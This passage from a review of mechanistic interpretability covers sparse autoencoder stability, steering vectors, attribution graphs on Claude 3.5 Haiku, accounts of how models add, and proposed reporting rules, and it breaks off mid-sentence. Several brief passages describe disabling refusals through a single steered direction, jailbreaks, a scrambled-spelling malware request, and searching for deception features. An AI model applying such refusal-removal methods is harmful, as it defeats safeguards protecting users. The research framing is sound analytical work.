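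The unstable features change individually from run to run, but together they occupy much the same region of the activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues explain this with an artificial example in 32 dimensions, where 80 true features point in all directions and 20 more lie in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 every time, but found the features in the plane only about a quarter of the time, because a few directions can describe a plane in many ways and each run produced a different description.

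Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this explanation is less certain for the unstable features in GPT-2. Those features spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, far more than the two of a plane. Even an arbitrary subspace of that size would capture about 60% of their variance. The better evidence is that the main directions of the unstable features from one run fit the unstable features of another run nearly as well as that run's own main directions do.

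On a GPT-2 with random weights, almost no features were stable across runs, although many labels still scored well. Recurrence is therefore some evidence that a feature reflects what the network learned, but it doesn't prove that the feature is a working part. Every run minimizes the same loss, so if that loss favors "blue square" features, they will recur. An older type of autoencoder with the summed penalty had 76% to 81% stable features, more than TopK, but it reconstructed the activations less well at similar sparsity.

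The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues moved features from a dictionary of 1,536 into one of 768. Of the larger dictionary's features, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller one, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure". Adding such features usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was missing information as well as describing some of it more coarsely.

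Leask and colleagues trained an autoencoder on the directions of another autoencoder's 49,152 features. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into a sum of pieces for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's pieces, GPT-4o-mini could pick the right feature out of five 73% of the time. Leask and colleagues conclude that features of large dictionaries are often not atomic. That is probably right about the directions, though the pieces explained only 55% of their variance. These results don't show whether the network itself uses the pieces of the Einstein feature separately. A later layer might read the whole direction at once. Finding out would require changing one piece at a time.

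### Steering as stimulation

Steering means adding a vector to the activations while a model runs:

new activation = h + λ·v

The vector v can be a feature's direction or, commonly, the average activation on prompts with some behavior minus the average on prompts without it. λ is the strength. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) cites work in which a single direction was enough to switch a chatbot's refusals on or off.

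This is the counterpart of passing a current into one of the worm's neurons. It shows that the direction can cause refusals, but not that harmful requests normally cause refusals through it. Showing that also requires inhibition and recording, and the experiments must meet the matching condition. A researcher should therefore first record how strongly v is present when the model refuses without intervention, then choose λ to stay in that range. If refusals appear only at ten times the natural strength, the experiment shows a way to control the model but very little about how it works.

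A steering strength λ that is both natural and effective can be hard to find. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that λ must be large enough to overcome what the model would otherwise do, yet small enough to keep the activations in their usual region, and that the right value may differ between inputs. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes, in its model of steering, that outputs get worse as activations leave that region.

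In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged its layer-28 activations for each answer. The seven averages lie in order around a loop. They then moved the activation in small steps from one day's average to another's. When they followed the loop, the model's answer passed through the days in between. When they took a straight line, which left the loop, the answer jumped between days that are not neighbors. In some of their tasks, unrelated words became more likely than any of the proper answers near the middle of the straight line.

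If the loop were a perfect circle, the midpoint of the line from Tuesday to Friday would be only 22% of the radius from the center, where no natural activation lies. The middle of the line therefore violates the matching condition, even though both ends are natural and every step is small. Keeping λ low is not enough, because the safe direction depends on the activation's current position.

Mishra and colleagues prove a much broader claim, that in transformers with smooth activation functions, a steered activation almost surely equals no activation that any prompt produces. Prompts can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so their activations form a countable set of points in a continuous space, and a shifted activation has zero probability of landing exactly on one of them. They rightly conclude that steering a model into harmful behavior doesn't show that some prompt would do the same. But the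 theorem alone doesn't discredit steering as evidence, because it applies even to a shift of one billionth. The matching condition doesn't require identical values, so the relevant measure is the distance to the nearest natural activations. Mishra and colleagues did search for prompts that came close, and found large distances.

The intervention also needs to match when the feature is normally active. The standard procedure adds v at every token, whereas even the stable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' study were active at only 0.44% of tokens on average. Keeping a feature active at every token may have effects that never occur during its normal, brief activations.

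Finally, a feature should have the same effect wherever it is claimed to operate. Lee and colleagues report that steering effects vary widely between inputs, and that a refusal feature identified on chat conversations did not carry over to ordinary web text. They add that several different features can influence one behavior, and that there is no principled way to identify which one the model uses.

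### Useful parts that are not unique

Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than as the list of features the network uses. Leask and colleagues similarly advise trying dictionaries of several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task. On this view, it was a mistake to expect a unique dictionary, because two different ones can both be useful.

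Suppose one run uses two features to describe the plane in which a model represents the weekdays, and another run uses two others at a different angle. Moving the activation from Tuesday to Wednesday is the same change in both descriptions and has the same effect on the model, so this test gives no reason to prefer either description. In that case, the model's behavior depends on the plane rather than on either pair of features, but the result of ablating one feature alone will depend on which run it came from.

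The comparison with maps also holds only if both maps show the same towns. Two dictionaries may leave out different features, as the ones with 768 and 1,536 features did. Such gaps don't matter if the goal is to find some feature that helps with a task, but they defeat the more ambitious hope, described by Paulo and Belrose, of listing every feature in a model to check, for example, that it will never lie. If a third of the features in a dictionary appear in none of eight other runs, failing to find a deception feature in any one dictionary is very weak evidence that the model has none.

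## Traced answers in production language models

An incomplete dictionary of features can still help explain a particular answer if it contains the features that produced that answer. Researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace how a language model gets from a prompt to its next token through the features active along the way. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and tests it mostly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

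### A substitute for the MLP blocks

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP block. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's MLP block and of every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features' activations a_ℓ and the predicted output ŷ_ℓ are

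a_ℓ = σ(E_ℓ·x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ·a_1 + D_2→ℓ·a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ·a_ℓ

where E and D are learned matrices and σ sets every value below a threshold to zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, training minimizes the squared error plus a charge for active features. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token, and its reconstruction error is 21.7%.

Replacing every MLP block's output with these predictions gives a replacement model whose attention heads still run as usual. The best replacement for the research model matched the original's top next-token prediction on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, so agreement is probably higher on ordinary text.

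This figure depends heavily on the choice of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement between a 0.6-billion-parameter model and its replacement on the paper's own prompts. The paper found no circuit of a certain kind in that model and concludes that a poor replacement can't be the reason. That conclusion is too strong, because a replacement can produce the same tokens as the model in a different way.

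### From active features to a graph

The replacement model agrees with the original half the time, so it is a poor guide to any single answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a "local" replacement model for each prompt, which uses more values from the original's run. At every layer and token, they add the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one as a fixed vector called an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each head attends to each position) and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The local model then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes would guarantee it even if the transcoder predicted only zeros.

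Freezing makes the arithmetic between features linear. The effect of an active feature s on a later feature t is

effect = a_s × w_st

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_st adds up all the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen heads. The input to t, before the threshold, is the sum of the effects from all earlier features, tokens and error nodes. An attribution graph has a node for each of these and for the likely outputs, with an arrow for each effect.

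Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program estimates how much each node influences the output along all paths. It keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of that influence. This typically removes 90% of the nodes and leaves about one arrow in 500.

Researchers then label the remaining features and group related ones by hand into "supernodes". For example, when a model completes an acronym, three features for the word "digital" can form one group, since only the first letter matters. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate this step.

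### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state and then its capital, or it might have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital", which promotes naming some capital city. This group and the Texas features together activate features that promote "Austin". Some arrows also run directly from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

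To find out whether Haiku itself works this way, Lindsey and colleagues intervened in the original model. They had settled the labels and groups before measuring any effects. They inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values:

- Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals.
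- Inhibiting the features for "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features largely unchanged.
- Inhibiting "say a capital" made Haiku continue with something other than a capital.

They also traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of features for California. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

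This swap is the best evidence for the two-step route, because the graph specifically predicts "Sacramento", an answer that a memorized link from Dallas to Austin could not produce. Together with the recordings from the normal run, the experiments come close to the matched set for the worm.

However, the experiments only partly satisfy the matching condition, because these features never take negative values in normal use. Ameisen and colleagues explain that setting features to zero often changes the output too little, and that features they add often need to be much stronger than is typical. They suspect the features capture only part of the mechanism. The experiments therefore support the existence of a Texas step, but don't measure how much of the answer depends on it and how much on the shortcut.

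Some of the agreement between the interventions and the graph is also automatic. The researchers compute the altered MLP outputs for a range of layers in advance and hold them fixed. Within that range, inhibiting one feature must change the next as the arrow indicates, because the same weights determine both the arrow and the change. Only effects after that range, including the effect on the final answer, can differ from what the graph indicates. In the Dallas case, the method may be part of the reason the Texas features weakened, but it does not explain the new answers.

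Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from these successes, and even these, they say, reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

### Whether the substitute explains the original

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the research model's graphs more systematically. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effects on later features with the predicted ones, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same small change in the original model and in its local replacement. One layer later, the directions in which the two models' activations had shifted had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Over further layers, the similarity declined and the sizes of the shifts differed enormously.

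Larger transcoders reconstructed the activations better but matched the original model's responses slightly less well, so better reconstruction does not necessarily mean a better explanation of the mechanism.

The cross-layer design can hide steps that the original model takes. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, and Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other from layer to layer. The cross-layer version merges the repeated features into features at the first layer, which makes the graph easier to read. But if the original model does build up "Denmark" through this back-and-forth, the simpler graph misrepresents the mechanism.

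A graph is therefore best treated as a how-possibly model, a description of parts that could produce the answer. Interventions in the original model can show that some of the graph's claims describe the actual mechanism. In the Dallas example, they show this for a few broad groups of features, but not for the many individual arrows within and between those groups. Barez and colleagues still list the fidelity of such proxies as an open problem.

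### Attention patterns and error nodes

Because attention is frozen, the graphs show what information the heads move but not why they move it. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph shows only that "Sally" occurred earlier. The explanation, familiar from induction heads, is that a head attends to "Sally" because it came after an earlier "Aunt". Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Haiku was asked for the year in which World War II ended, the graph traced its answer, "B", to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It did not show how Haiku identified option B, 1945, as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found other features that seem to mark the correct option. They suspect that these features work by influencing attention, an effect the graph leaves out.

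Filling this gap has been a main aim of later work. A head's attention score is the product of a query and a key, both of which depend on the features at their positions. If those features have activations a_i and b_j, the score is approximately

score = sum over all pairs of a_i × b_j × m_ij

where m_ij is fixed by the head's weights. For "Aunt Sally", one would expect a large term for the pair "the current token is Aunt" and "the previous token was Aunt". The difficulty is the number of pairs: with 235 active features at each position, there are about 55,000 for every head and every two positions.

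*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds the results to attribution graphs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a few interpretable dimensions in which queries and keys match. A team called OpenMOSS has built a replacement model for Qwen3-1.7B that uses sparse attention units in place of the attention layers, as well as transcoders. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, now offers graphs from this model and lists the pairs of features that contribute most to where each unit attends.

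One can also retrain the model so that there is less attention to explain, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) did with GPT-2. After retraining, accounting for 90% of the attention-mediated effects between features took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. But the resulting graphs describe the retrained GPT-2, and the original model may work differently.

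Error nodes are the other large gap, since they influence the answer but nobody can interpret them or trace them further back. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from.

Two scores measure the effect of error nodes. "Completeness", which has yet another meaning here, is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens. Suppose a path runs from a token through two features to the output, and an error node supplies 20% of the input at each of the three steps. Completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or about 0.51.

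*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) chooses the strongest features across all layers together instead of a fixed number in each layer. This raised completeness from 0.894 to 0.902 and the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617, which means more than a third of the influence still came from error nodes. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes an open tool for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Both models are small and the prompts may be easier, so these scores don't show that the share from error nodes is shrinking in large models.

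### Three accounts of addition

Several teams have studied how language models add, which makes it possible to check one method's account against others.

Given "calc: 36+59=", Haiku answers 95. Ameisen and colleagues traced this answer to two main paths. One works with approximate sizes, and in it features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. The other handles last digits, and includes a "lookup" feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes sums ending in 5. Together the paths lead to 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

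The lookup features are there for a mathematical reason. Suppose a feature reads the two numbers directly, so its input is g(a) + h(b), and it is active when this is positive. If it detects a sum of 5, it must be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. But

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

so if both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right is too, and the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The network therefore needs an intermediate step that recognizes particular combinations.

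The interventions mostly fit this account. Inhibiting the last-digit features weakened the last-digit path and left the approximate one mostly intact. Suppressing the feature for 6 made Haiku answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. Suppressing the feature for 9, however, gave 91 instead of the 92 that the same reasoning would predict. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had found the sum, it described the school method of carrying the 1, which matches neither path.

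In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) first fit the model's activation for each number with a helix, using nine values: the number itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. In GPT-J, an older open model with six billion parameters, patching in the fitted vector for one of the numbers raised the right answer's score by up to 7.21 logits, compared with 8.34 for the real vector and 3.09 for a polynomial fit.

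"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" concludes that models represent numbers as helices and add by rotating them, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition. In GPT-J, attention heads move the helices for the two numbers to the last position, MLP blocks 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and blocks 19 to 27 convert that helix into an answer. The researchers could not isolate the calculation that combines the helices. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models.

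Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, start with individual neurons and find many small rules. For example, on "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama3-8B is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it promotes all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other properties, such as whether the first number is even. No single rule determines the answer, but many of them promote the correct one. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons for one kind of rule, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that rule applies to, and by less on other problems.

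| | Parallel paths | Trigonometry | Many rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude 3.5 Haiku; an 18-layer model | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and 70B |
| Problems | sums of numbers from 0 to 99 | sums of numbers from 0 to 99 | four operations, with larger numbers |
| Main evidence | a traced answer, with features inhibited | patching with fitted representations | ablating neurons by rule |
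| How much it covers | not measured for the highlighted paths | in GPT-J, formulas for the top neurons keep about 75% of the performance | in Llama3-8B, rules fit 91% of the top neurons |

These percentages measure different things and can't be ranked. A neuron counts as following a rule if its strongest activations overlap with the rule's problems by more than 60%, so many matches could be rough. Nikankin and colleagues also report a faithfulness of 0.96, but this is for a circuit of whole MLP blocks and attention heads. Faithfulness compares the right answer's score with the highest score, so 0.96 doesn't mean the circuit gets 96% of problems right.

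### Whether the accounts conflict

Differences between models can explain only part of the disagreement, since GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B appear in two of the studies.

Much of it disappears when we separate how a model represents numbers from how it calculates with them. A number's place on the circle that repeats every ten steps depends only on its last digit. A feature that maps the last digits 6 and 9 to 5 therefore puts the sum in the right place on this circle without any trigonometry. Similarly, the circle that repeats every 100 steps and the straight line indicate roughly how large the sum is. Ameisen and colleagues also see the two paths in Haiku as more and less precise versions of the clock method.

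For the same reason, a helix for the sum is weaker evidence for the clock than Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest. It shows how the model represents the result, which a lookup table could also have produced. Some of the small rules also fit the helix, since "the first number is even" repeats every two steps. But a rule for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't repeat. Ameisen and colleagues also found features in Haiku for sums that start with 9 or 95, which waves describe poorly.

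Researchers still disagree about whether the late layers read only the helix for the sum or whether many late neurons apply rules to the original numbers. This could be tested on a problem GPT-J gets right, such as 36 + 59. After block 18, a researcher could replace the part of the sum's helix that represents the last digit with its value from 36 + 58. If the late blocks read only the sum's helix, the answer should become 94. If many late neurons apply rules to the original numbers, 95 should keep some of its support. Kantamneni and Tegmark's fits favor the helix, because the inputs of GPT-J's late neurons depended mostly on the sum, but the fits are not an intervention of this kind.

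Models may also use a mixture of these methods. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that models often use different kinds of mechanism in parallel, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that the clock may be one method among several. In all these accounts, models combine rough size with exact information about digits, but the present evidence doesn't settle how GPT-J works out the last digit. If GPT-J has lookup features like Haiku's, disabling the one for 6 and 9 should make it worse at 36 + 59 but not at 34 + 52.

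### From one prompt to a capacity

On its own, the graph for 36 + 59 would be weak evidence about addition, but Ameisen and colleagues could also check what each feature does on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The check exposed errors such as their earlier conclusion, based on examples of ordinary text, that the lookup feature for 6 and 9 was a feature for sums ending in 5. In most areas, nobody can list every relevant input, so mistakes like this would be much harder to notice.

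The same lookup feature was also active outside arithmetic problems, for instance just before the year 1995 in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed Haiku's prediction to 1998. This is good evidence that the lookup step is part of a general ability to add, although Lindsey and colleagues don't know how the model recognizes that a citation calls for addition.

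Other cases show why one graph can't establish a general capacity. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku sometimes picks a rhyming word before it starts the line that ends with it, but they found features for such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Haiku does not always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words. Lindsey and colleagues rightly describe their case studies as existence proofs. The Dallas graph and its interventions show that Haiku can take two steps to an answer, but not how often it does.

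Counting how often a step occurs across prompts is difficult because the active features change from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues took twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. A researcher must decide which features count as the same part before saying that two graphs share a step. If researchers make that decision separately for each graph, they can find the step they expect almost anywhere. They could measure how general the step is by grouping the features in advance and testing those groups on randomly chosen prompts.

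## Audits of published claims and proposed reporting rules

A researcher who groups features before seeing the results commits to an assumption that others can check. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined how often published papers state their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the evidence to single out the claimed cause. Activation patching, for example, assumes that a patch doesn't activate a normally idle pathway. That assumption fails in the subspace patching illusion.

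### Ten papers and thirty abstracts

Lin and Liu picked ten papers, including Wang and colleagues' study of indirect object identification and Makelov and colleagues' study of the patching illusion. One person coded each paper on four questions.

| Question | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and name the basis for it? | explicit claim with a basis: 0; explicit claim without one: 2; implied claim: 8 |
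| Does the main text state the assumptions? | in a section of their own: 0; in part: 6; not at all: 4 |
| Does the paper test whether the claim is false? | yes: 0; only a sensitivity analysis: 3; no: 7 |
| Does a score stand in for the assumptions? | yes: 5; partly: 3; no: 2 |

Lin and Liu consider the last question the most important. A paper gets a "yes" if it uses a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions this requires. The omission matters because 85 different circuits in one tiny network computed XOR perfectly. Only two papers avoided the problem, and both were about how methods fail.

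Lin and Liu's coding of Wang and colleagues' paper is doubtful, however. They record no test that could have counted against the paper's claim, but Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would show their circuit to be incomplete, found some, and reported the failure. Lin and Liu also write that Wang and colleagues never addressed the possibility of parallel pathways, although the paper describes eight backup heads.

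In a larger audit, two people independently coded 30 papers, and neither found one with a section on identification assumptions. But they had only the title, abstract, year, venue and research area of each paper. Coders can't tell from an abstract whether the main text contains such a section, so they were almost certain to count zero. Lin and Liu disclose this restriction but still treat the count as their most robust finding. The only good evidence for this finding comes from the first ten papers, whose main text the coder searched.

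The two coders found that 19 of the 30 papers used a score in place of assumptions if disagreements were settled in the paper's favor, and 26 if they were not. The stricter count included all six papers on sparse autoencoders but only two of seven on activation patching. Agreement between the coders was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.43 on this question and 0.26 on whether a paper states its assumptions. When another person recoded the 30 papers, agreement with the earlier codes on assumptions was only 0.08. Lin and Liu argue that low agreement strengthens their case because it shows how unclearly papers state their assumptions, but it could equally show that the coding rules were unclear.

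They acknowledge that they chose the ten papers by hand, so the audit can't show how common these problems are. They recommend a rule modeled on econometrics, where authors are expected to state what their causal conclusions depend on. A paper would have to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether its claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section.
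4. For each core assumption, test it, show what happens if it fails, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

For the indirect object circuit, the list would include the assumption that the circuit contains every pathway for the task. Wang and colleagues' own search had already cast doubt on this assumption, so the rule would mainly have required them to state that doubt next to the 87% faithfulness figure. The rule would have changed early papers on sparse autoencoders more, because they would have had to state the assumption that the dictionary recovers the network's own features, which Leask and colleagues tested only later.

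### The causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues examine the wording of claims. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of causal question and illustrate it with a chatbot's refusals.

- **Association:** Do certain activations go along with refusal? A probe can answer this, but it can't show that the layer computes the refusal.
- **Intervention:** Does setting the activations h to some value h̃ change how often the model refuses? This compares P(refusal | do(h = h̃)) with P(refusal), where "do" marks a value that the researcher imposes. A difference shows that intervening there affects refusals under the tested conditions. It doesn't show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals).
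- **Counterfactual:** A particular jailbreak has worked. What change to the activations would have made the model refuse that same prompt? The answer applies to that one run and can't be extended to other prompts without further assumptions.

Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one. But the top rung is easier to reach in a network than in medicine. A researcher can rerun a prompt with one activation changed, as Lincroft and colleagues did with the Colosseum, but a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it on the same occasion. It is much harder to show that the activation stands for the concept of refusal, or that no other explanation fits. Joshi and colleagues discuss this problem, called identifiability, separately.

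In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the rung of each method with the rung of the language used to report its results, for 186 claims from 50 papers. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, did the main coding under human oversight. The language was on a higher rung than the method in 53.5% of claims, and two rungs higher in 12.4%. Papers on circuits had the highest average rate of overstatement, at 64%, and overstatement was no worse in abstracts than in the rest of the text. Joshi and colleagues stress that the study measures how readers could interpret the language, not whether the findings are true. One of the papers they use to illustrate overstatement reports an algorithm that several other groups have confirmed.

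The percentage is sensitive to how the claims are coded. The scheme treats "may encode" the same as "encodes". Coding conventional phrases such as "the circuit" more leniently lowers the figure to 47%, and the same model produced 41.9% when it coded the claims again with a fixed prompt. Seven language models agreed only moderately on the rung of the language (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement), below the 0.6 threshold the researchers had set in advance.

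Joshi and colleagues also classify the word "encodes" inconsistently. Their coding scheme puts it on the top rung, so a paper that says a probe shows what a model "encodes" is counted as overstating its evidence by two rungs. But their checklist for authors puts "X encodes Y" on the bottom rung, the same rung as probe evidence. This inconsistency makes the percentage hard to trust, but it also supports their advice. If they use the word in both senses, other readers probably do too, so authors should state exactly what they measured.

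The ladder is less demanding of published work than one might expect. Arditi and colleagues titled their 2024 paper *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The coding scheme places "mediates" on the middle rung, with steering and ablation, so the verb can stay. Joshi and colleagues would object to the stronger claim that the model has a refusal variable, because successful steering doesn't establish that.

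### Four kinds of method

Also in May 2026, Lee and colleagues published a paper that rates types of methods rather than individual papers. They ask whether a method's claims are falsifiable (a test could show they are wrong), reproducible (researchers find the same mechanism in new runs and after small changes) and predictive (they specify what will happen under new conditions).

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
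|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | maybe | no | maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | yes | maybe | no |
| Attention patterns | no | no | no |
| Probes | maybe | yes | maybe |

A concept bottleneck model is trained to base its answer on concepts that experts have labeled, such as signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray. Experts can correct a concept that the model gets wrong and see whether the answer improves.

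No method in the table gets three yeses, but Lee and colleagues give no scoring rules, so its ratings are their judgment rather than measurements. The table also leaves out circuits, which have produced some of the most testable claims in the field. Rating methods at all may be a mistake, because one method can support claims of very different quality. A probe, for example, can test whether people can decode something from a network, but not whether the network uses it.

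### Two explanations of one network

Two other proposals start from the same published disagreement. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn group operations, a family of tasks that includes modular addition. Stander and colleagues gave an incompatible explanation in 2024. Wu and colleagues then found that both explanations were partly right, and that differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare directly.

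Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, in *Evaluating Explanations*, ask which of two competing explanations one should prefer. An explanation must first be valid, which means that it describes the network itself, refers to real things inside it, gives a causal chain and makes testable predictions. They present this definition in a companion paper, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Valid explanations then compete on "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The three that matter most for choosing are simplicity, fruitfulness (success on data that nobody had when they proposed the explanation) and being hard to vary. For the last of these, they define

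score(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is the complexity of explanation E. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises its score. For the network that adds correctly except on (7, 7, 7), writing the exception into the explanation is worthwhile only if the gain in fit is larger than the added complexity.

The result depends on how one measures simplicity. In the example with three colors and three shapes, counting active features favored the dictionary of nine combinations. Measuring description length removes that advantage. Picking one of nine combinations takes about 3.2 bits, the same as picking one of three colors and one of three shapes, and a dictionary of six features is shorter to write down than one of nine. Ayonrinde and Jaburi favor description length for sparse autoencoders but accept that the right measure of simplicity is an open question.

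In the dispute over group operations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework would have required comparing both explanations on accuracy and simplicity, for instance with compact proofs. That might not have settled the dispute. The two accounts of the one-neuron network, with a and b swapped, would tie unless someone silenced the neuron. The virtues therefore distinguish between explanations best when the data include interventions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also criticize circuit research for explaining one task at a time and offering few general laws about which circuits to expect. This seems fair, although induction heads, which models reuse in many tasks, are a partial exception.

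In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose continuous public review to complement ordinary peer review. Researchers would post replications, negative results and criticisms on a shared platform, and guidelines would emerge from these discussions. The platform would also link each claim to the experiments and assumptions it rests on, and warn people who follow the claim if an assumption proves false. They cite as a precedent the minimum reporting rules that biologists adopted for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once.

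The platform could have shown the conflict over group operations earlier, but someone would still have had to do the third study. It would have helped more when Miller and colleagues showed that earlier comparisons had wrongly faulted three search methods for missing a connection. Readers of those comparisons would have learned from the linked claims that the reference answer used to score the methods had changed. Lan and colleagues admit that the platform needs active users, whom they have yet to recruit.

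### Relevance, role and organization

In November 2026, Hu and colleagues published a set of principles in the form of questions for researchers to return to as evidence comes in. How much does the result depend on the measurement? Is the chosen unit, such as a neuron or a circuit, the right one? Does the network use the information found there? What does that part of the network do? How do the parts depend on one another? What stays the same across training runs and conditions?

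The microprocessor study shows why it helps to ask about causal relevance, role and organization separately. The lesions established that some transistors were causally relevant to Donkey Kong, but they did not establish the transistors' role, such as carrying a digit, or their organization, such as how they worked with the rest of the adder.

Hu and colleagues illustrate organization with an experiment on mice by Li and colleagues (2016). Before a mouse makes a movement that it has learned to delay, activity in a motor region on both sides of its brain predicts what the movement will be. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Each side can therefore maintain the plan by itself and help to restore the other. Silencing only one side would not have shown whether the recovery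 came from that side or from the other.

Ablating the name mover heads in GPT-2 small, both alone and together with their backup heads, follows the same logic. Researchers can use the principles to identify which question is still open, but the principles don't specify how much evidence is enough to answer it.

### Five dimensions

Barez and colleagues turn similar concerns into measurements. They recommend that researchers report results on all five of these dimensions, including the unfavorable ones:

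- Attribution faithfulness: whether a method's importance scores match the effects of real interventions.
- Completeness, in yet another sense: how much of the behavior the named parts account for.
- Stability: whether the finding survives new seeds, settings and paraphrases.
- Causal validity: whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behavior.
- Human interpretability: whether the explanation helps people.

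For a set of parts S and a measure of performance M, two of the scores are

necessity = 1 − M(network without S) / M(whole network)

sufficiency = M(only S active) / M(whole network)

By this formula, the indirect object circuit has a sufficiency of 0.87, while Gao and Gao's 189 heads would score 2.1 on prompts with rare words. Barez and colleagues take a high value to mean that the parts produce much of the behavior, but the 2.1 is high because the circuit leaves out heads that oppose the answer. They note that two of their other scores can go out of range and suggest bounded versions. Bounding sufficiency would help only if the bounded score penalized overshooting.

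Their test of human interpretability is the most distinctive part of the proposal:

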